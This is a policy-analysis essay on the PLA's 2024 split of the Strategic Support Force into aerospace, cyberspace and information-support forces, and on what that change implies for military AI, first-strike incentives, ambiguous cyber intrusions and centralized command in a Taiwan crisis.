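The former Space Systems Department is now the Aerospace Force, and the Network Systems Department is now the Cyberspace Force. The Information Support Force grew out of the base that ran the PLA's communications networks, and Xi raised that base's grade to match the other two forces. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission and rank one level below the theater commands. The SSF had the same rank as the theater commands, which Wuthnow thinks made coordination harder.

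The Aerospace Force probably keeps the reconnaissance satellites, launch sites and tracking stations, and the Cyberspace Force the hackers, listening stations and jammers. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, expects in *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) that concentrating cyber and electronic warfare expertise could make China's offensive operations more sophisticated. The Information Support Force maintains the fiber-optic network and the communications brigades that serve the theaters. Dahm thinks it also runs the "integrated command platform", the PLA's main computer architecture for command. If so, many AI tools for commanders would have to work on systems this force controls.

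Xi appears to want the Information Support Force to take the lead on AI. When he inspected it in December 2024, he presented it as a driver of innovation that would integrate technologies such as AI, according to Defense One (2025). According to the same article, the force is also expected to connect the Cyberspace Force's offensive capabilities with the Aerospace Force's surveillance. Wuthnow considers it "logical to assume" that the force's upgrades will include AI tools to help commanders make decisions, and he thinks its higher grade will help it lobby for money and authority. Xi was giving instructions and Wuthnow was drawing an inference, and neither identified a program that the force has put into service.

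The new structure also separates the job from the resources needed to do it. If the successors kept their predecessors' units, as Costello and McReynolds expect, the four research institutes went to the Cyberspace Force and the satellite images to the Aerospace Force. The Information Support Force got the networks. To build a program that matches the destroyer's image to its radar signal, the Information Support Force would need data from the Aerospace Force and data, and perhaps engineers, from the Cyberspace Force. It has no authority over either. A theater commander who wanted the result would also have to ask for it, because, as Wuthnow notes, even the Eastern Theater, which would fight a war over Taiwan, has no space, cyber or information forces of its own.

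## What the analysis implies for military AI competition and risk

Central control of satellites, hackers and networks may let the PLA see further and coordinate better, but it also gives an enemy more to attack and leaves junior officers with fewer decisions to make. Costello and his co-authors made these points about networks and organization, and applying them to AI requires premises they did not supply.

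### Dependence on networks

Costello and McReynolds used Chinese military writings to work out how the PLA would attack an enemy's "system of systems", meaning its linked sensors, headquarters and weapons.

1. Before any fighting, psychological operations and jamming raise the risks for the adversary. Jamming makes a useful warning because it falls short of a missile strike and, unlike a cyber attack, does not give away a secret route into a network.
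2. Once China's leaders consider war inevitable, cyber attacks and precision missile strikes begin together.
3. If the plan works, each kind of attack makes the other more effective, and the paralyzed enemy soon gives in.
4. If the war drags on, cyber attacks matter less, and jamming and missiles do most of the work.

In his 2018 testimony, Costello pointed out that China was acquiring the same weakness, because the PLA comes to depend on satellites, computer networks and radio as it moves farther from its coast. He inferred that doubt about China's ability to dominate information, or to protect its own use of information, "may restrain" its military expansion, or at least make sustained operations look less viable.

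Wuthnow later applied similar reasoning to Taiwan, advising the United States to exploit the PLA's weaknesses so that the PLA stays doubtful of success. Chinese leaders do seem to have doubts. Frohman and Rausch write in *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* that corruption, poor personnel and a lack of recent combat experience lower leaders' confidence in the PLA's readiness to confront the United States. But those doubts are mostly about people and equipment rather than networks, which were the subject of Costello's inference.

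Extended to AI, the analysis implies that software that combines data from many sensors will deepen the dependence. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) lend this some support in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, where they treat integration as the key to the PLA's AI goals. A headquarters that has stopped training staff to plot ships by hand could be worse off after a jamming attack than one that never had the software.

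The PLA may be harder to disrupt than this suggests. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) describes Chinese command networks as having more resilience and redundancy than the American and NATO systems the PLA learned from, with underground fiber-optic cables backed up by satellites and short-wave radio. But cables cannot reach a ship at sea or a missile in flight, so forces become easier to disrupt as they move away from the mainland. In a war over Taiwan, fought close to China's coast, the PLA would probably be less exposed than Costello's argument about distant operations implies.

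### Restraint or a first strike

Reliance on vulnerable networks could also make China more willing to attack. Costello and McReynolds's own premises support this opposite conclusion. They write that cyber attacks and missile strikes favor whoever moves first, and they cite the PLA theorist Ye Zheng, who regards information operations as "offense-dominant" because a secret route into a network loses much of its value after its first use. If both sides rely on vulnerable networks, each has a reason to attack first.

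A calculation, which is not Costello's, shows when each conclusion applies. Suppose a government counts continued peace as zero and expects to lose *f* if it strikes first and a larger amount, *s*, if the enemy does. If *p* is the probability that the enemy will attack, the government's expected loss from waiting is *p* × *s*. Striking first therefore has the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *f*/*s*.

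With *f* at 40 and *s* at 100, the government strikes only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 40 percent likely. Doubt about its own success raises *f*. If *f* rises to 60 and *s* stays at 100, the threshold rises to 60 percent. Exposure to a surprise attack raises *s*. If *s* is 200 and *f* is still 40, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

Costello's inference works best for a war of choice. Leaders who expect to gain from war have a negative *f* and may attack no matter how peaceful the other side looks. Doubt restrains them by turning the expected gain into a loss. In a crisis, when *p* is already high, exposure matters more and the opposite inference becomes stronger.

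This analysis changes how three of the testimony's four recommendations look. Costello wanted the United States to invest in electronic warfare, which he considered more reliable than cyber attack and less likely to escalate a conflict than missiles. Jammers that would survive a Chinese first strike raise *f*, which gives China more reason for restraint.

Costello also wanted US Cyber Command to make the SSF a priority target and develop ways to "decapitate or dismantle" it. Such cyber weapons work best when used by surprise at the start of a war, so Chinese leaders who feared them would mainly see a higher *s*. The recommendation therefore works against the restraint he hoped for. It also no longer has a single target, because three forces now do the SSF's work.

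Costello also recommended resisting the "fetish of the offense" and securing American government and business networks. He argued that threats of cyber retaliation lack the reliability and scale of nuclear threats, while good defenses leave an attacker unsure whether an old way in still works. This is the safest of the three recommendations because better defenses make a Chinese first strike less rewarding without giving China a new reason to fear waiting.

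PLA doctrine offers some reassurance about a Chinese first strike. According to Costello and McReynolds, PLA writings suggest that combined cyber and missile attacks are possible only after China has "verifiably achieved information dominance". Such dominance is hard to verify, which should encourage caution. AI could weaken that caution if a program reported that the enemy's networks were down with more certainty than the evidence justified.

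### Intrusions that are hard to read

Cyber espionage and cyber attack can use the same route into a network, which Costello and McReynolds thought was a good reason for the SSF to combine them. The two missions could share reconnaissance, and one commander could decide whether to keep a route open for intelligence or use it up in an attack. Costello and McReynolds also drew on Ye's argument that preparation for information warfare depends on timing more than on geography. Code planted months ahead may be harder to recognize as preparation for war than an army massing at a border, because it can look like ordinary spying.

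Costello's testimony warned that China might see any attack on the SSF as an attempt to stop China from using nuclear weapons or defending itself against them. He and McReynolds wrote that the SSF had a monopoly on space surveillance and early warning. Four large radars that can track objects for missile defense may have belonged to the Third Department, the PLA's main network-spying organization. Costello gave his warning directly after calling for ways to dismantle the SSF, and he did not explain how the United States could dismantle it without running that risk.

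Costello may have overstated the danger by saying the nuclear forces rely wholly on the SSF. Kania traces the PLA's automated command systems to a 1973 pilot project in the missile force, so that force has long had some command technology of its own. It more plausibly relies on others for satellite images and early warning.

AI would give an intruder another system to tamper with. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese technicians find American code on a server that sorts satellite data. The code might be meant to copy images, shut the server down, or make a recognition program overlook certain ships. Tampering with the recognition program could take a long time to rule out, because an altered program may fail only on particular images. If the same server helps warn of attacks on China, its operators may have to decide whether to trust it before they know what the code does. This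 scenario extends Costello's argument, since it assumes that the PLA uses the same AI system for conventional targeting and strategic warning.

A skeptic could reply that merging spies with attackers changes little for the victim, who sees the same code whichever office sent it. The United States has a similar arrangement, and Costello and McReynolds note that it has struggled to keep Cyber Command sufficiently separate from the National Security Agency. The target can also reveal an intrusion's purpose, since a water utility, for example, has few military secrets to steal. In the "Volt Typhoon" campaign, exposed in 2023, Chinese hackers gained access to American critical infrastructure, which Kania interprets as preparation for possible attacks.

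But before the reform, knowing which department was behind an intrusion gave investigators a clue to its purpose. An intrusion by the Third Department was more likely to be spying, while one by the Fourth was more likely to be preparation for an attack. The merger weakened that clue, though perhaps only gradually, since Costello and McReynolds wrote in 2018 that the SSF still had to combine the two departments' units and their separate career systems. The choice of target also reveals less about purpose when the target is a military network, because such networks are worth both spying on and disabling. Uncertainty about an intrusion's purpose is therefore most dangerous when it involves the sensors and command systems that military AI would use.

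Costello (2025) argues in *The Cyberspace Force* that the Cyberspace Force is a "bellwether" of which conflicts Beijing expects, because cyber operations will feature in the opening of any Chinese conflict. Watching where the force grows might reveal, over several years, which wars it is preparing for, but it would not help a technician decide within hours what a piece of code is for.

In 2018 the PLA also seemed to lack a doctrine for using force in cyberspace that would produce consistent decisions in a crisis. Costello's remaining recommendation addressed this gap. He thought Chinese officers disagreed about the right policy and would settle the question over the next ten years. In his view, American cyber operations, and American responses to Chinese ones, could therefore strengthen one side of the debate or set precedents that China would follow. The head of the Joint Staff's Network-Electronic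 Bureau had met legal scholars in Wuhan to discuss a NATO-sponsored study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which suggested some Chinese interest in rules. Early American practice in tampering with military AI could set precedents in the same way.

### Command from the top

The PLA's Integrated Command Platform makes it easier for a senior headquarters to bypass the levels below it, a practice known as skip-echelon command. According to Kania, the command systems the PLA introduced in the 1980s were fragmented, and the services could share little information. The General Staff's Informatization Department later oversaw the platform's development as a joint system.

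In 2018 Costello and McReynolds described distrust of decisions made at lower levels as a lasting feature of Chinese strategic culture, and suggested that the SSF might owe more to a need for control than to a wish to innovate. In China Brief in 2024, they left open whether tighter control would help. Skip-echelon orders should make the PLA more effective if its main problem is too many layers of command, but may do harm if success depends on initiative from below, as the US military believes. They were writing about reorganization and the command platform, so whether AI would strengthen the same tendency is a separate question.

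Since 2015 Chinese leaders have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. An AI program that sorts reports and drafts options might help officers in the field with several of these tasks. Kania reports that the PLA has tested decision aids in wargames, and that its researchers have proposed command systems built from several AI agents. A brigade with such a program and the authority to act on its advice could respond faster because it would not have to wait for headquarters.

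The best objection to Costello and McReynolds's either-or is that the PLA also says it wants initiative from below. An army can centralize control of its satellites and still let captains make tactical decisions. Kania describes an effort to combine central control of strategy with "subjective initiative" at the front. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* finds that the PLA expects frontline commanders to adapt to conditions and use their forces independently to pursue higher-level goals. It expects regulations to define when they may decide on the spot.

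Formal permission may not be enough to get lower-level officers to make decisions themselves, however. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that officers who know Beijing can see what they see pass decisions upward to avoid political risk. The purges have probably made this worse. In January 2026 the Defense Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. That left only Xi and one career disciplinary officer on a commission that normally has seven members.

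Official statements about AI do not establish who will make decisions. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the *PLA Daily* for articles saying that human commanders keep final authority over AI-enabled operations. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so statements of the principle became only slightly more frequent relative to the newspaper's coverage of the subject. The principle is also compatible with skip-echelon command, because the human who decides could be a general in Beijing.

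Lim sees a deeper problem in the data. Officers who fear for their careers may exaggerate their units' readiness, and a program that advises commanders would then rely on false reports. New disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that some reporting is dishonest. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discussed AI alongside data integrity, but none that connected misreporting under political pressure to the data for military AI. Censorship could explain this gap. The problem should affect a program that recommends which brigade to send much more than one that recognizes ships in satellite images, because only the first needs readiness reports.

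Kania's 2017 suggestion that distrust of officers could make AI attractive to Chinese leaders has since gained support. Lim cites a *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of PLA procurement requests. They concluded that the leadership may hope decision aids will make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of such requests by Georgetown University's CSET, includes decision-support systems for "cross-echelon" command. Such software could give a brigade information or let a distant headquarters supervise it more closely.

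On this evidence, AI decision aids are more likely to tighten control than to loosen it, at least while the purges continue. Tighter control would also make the PLA more vulnerable to jamming, since officers used to waiting for orders may do little when the orders stop. Small Wars Journal reports that PLA analysts recognize this danger, but that the PLA appears to be responding by giving senior officers a better picture of the battlefield instead of delegating more.

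Giving junior commanders more freedom without improving their skill and discipline could also lead to more aggressive behavior and increase the chance of war, according to a study described in Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns*. The study found that nuclear, space and cyber forces would probably stay under tight control even if junior commanders gained more freedom. Tight control makes it less likely that a ship's captain will start a war, but it also means that leaders in Beijing can misdirect many units at once if they have a false picture of the situation.

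### Quantum technology and the pace of competition

Kania and Costello's fullest account of technological competition is *Quantum Hegemony?* (2018), a report on quantum technology for the Center for a New American Security. They called the competition "a marathon, not a sprint" and thought that China, despite starting late, could catch up over decades and might even leapfrog some American military advantages. Quantum encryption could frustrate American eavesdropping, quantum navigation could reduce reliance on satellites, and quantum sensors could help find stealth aircraft or submarines. They cautioned that the timing was hard to predict and that supposedly unhackable networks would probably still have weaknesses. They urged Washington to fund research steadily, attract talent, work with private companies and study the cost of replacing vulnerable encryption. SCSP (2026), an American technology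 policy group, estimates that the Chinese government had spent about $15 billion on quantum technology by late 2024, compared with about $6 billion in US government research funding over seven years, although the two figures may not cover the same period.

In their work on quantum technology, Kania and Costello named AI as another field in which China wanted disruptive innovation with military uses, but they did not analyze it. Their advice on funding and talent applies readily to AI. It is also useful to ask, as they did, how a technology changes what a military depends on. Quantum navigation would free a ship from one vulnerable link, while AI that combines data from distant sensors would add several. The decades-long timetable does not fit AI models. Kania wrote in a 2025 paper that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 exposed a Chinese lag, and that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek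 in early 2025 was a major milestone. The timetable fits the work of connecting the PLA's sensors and training officers to use the data better.
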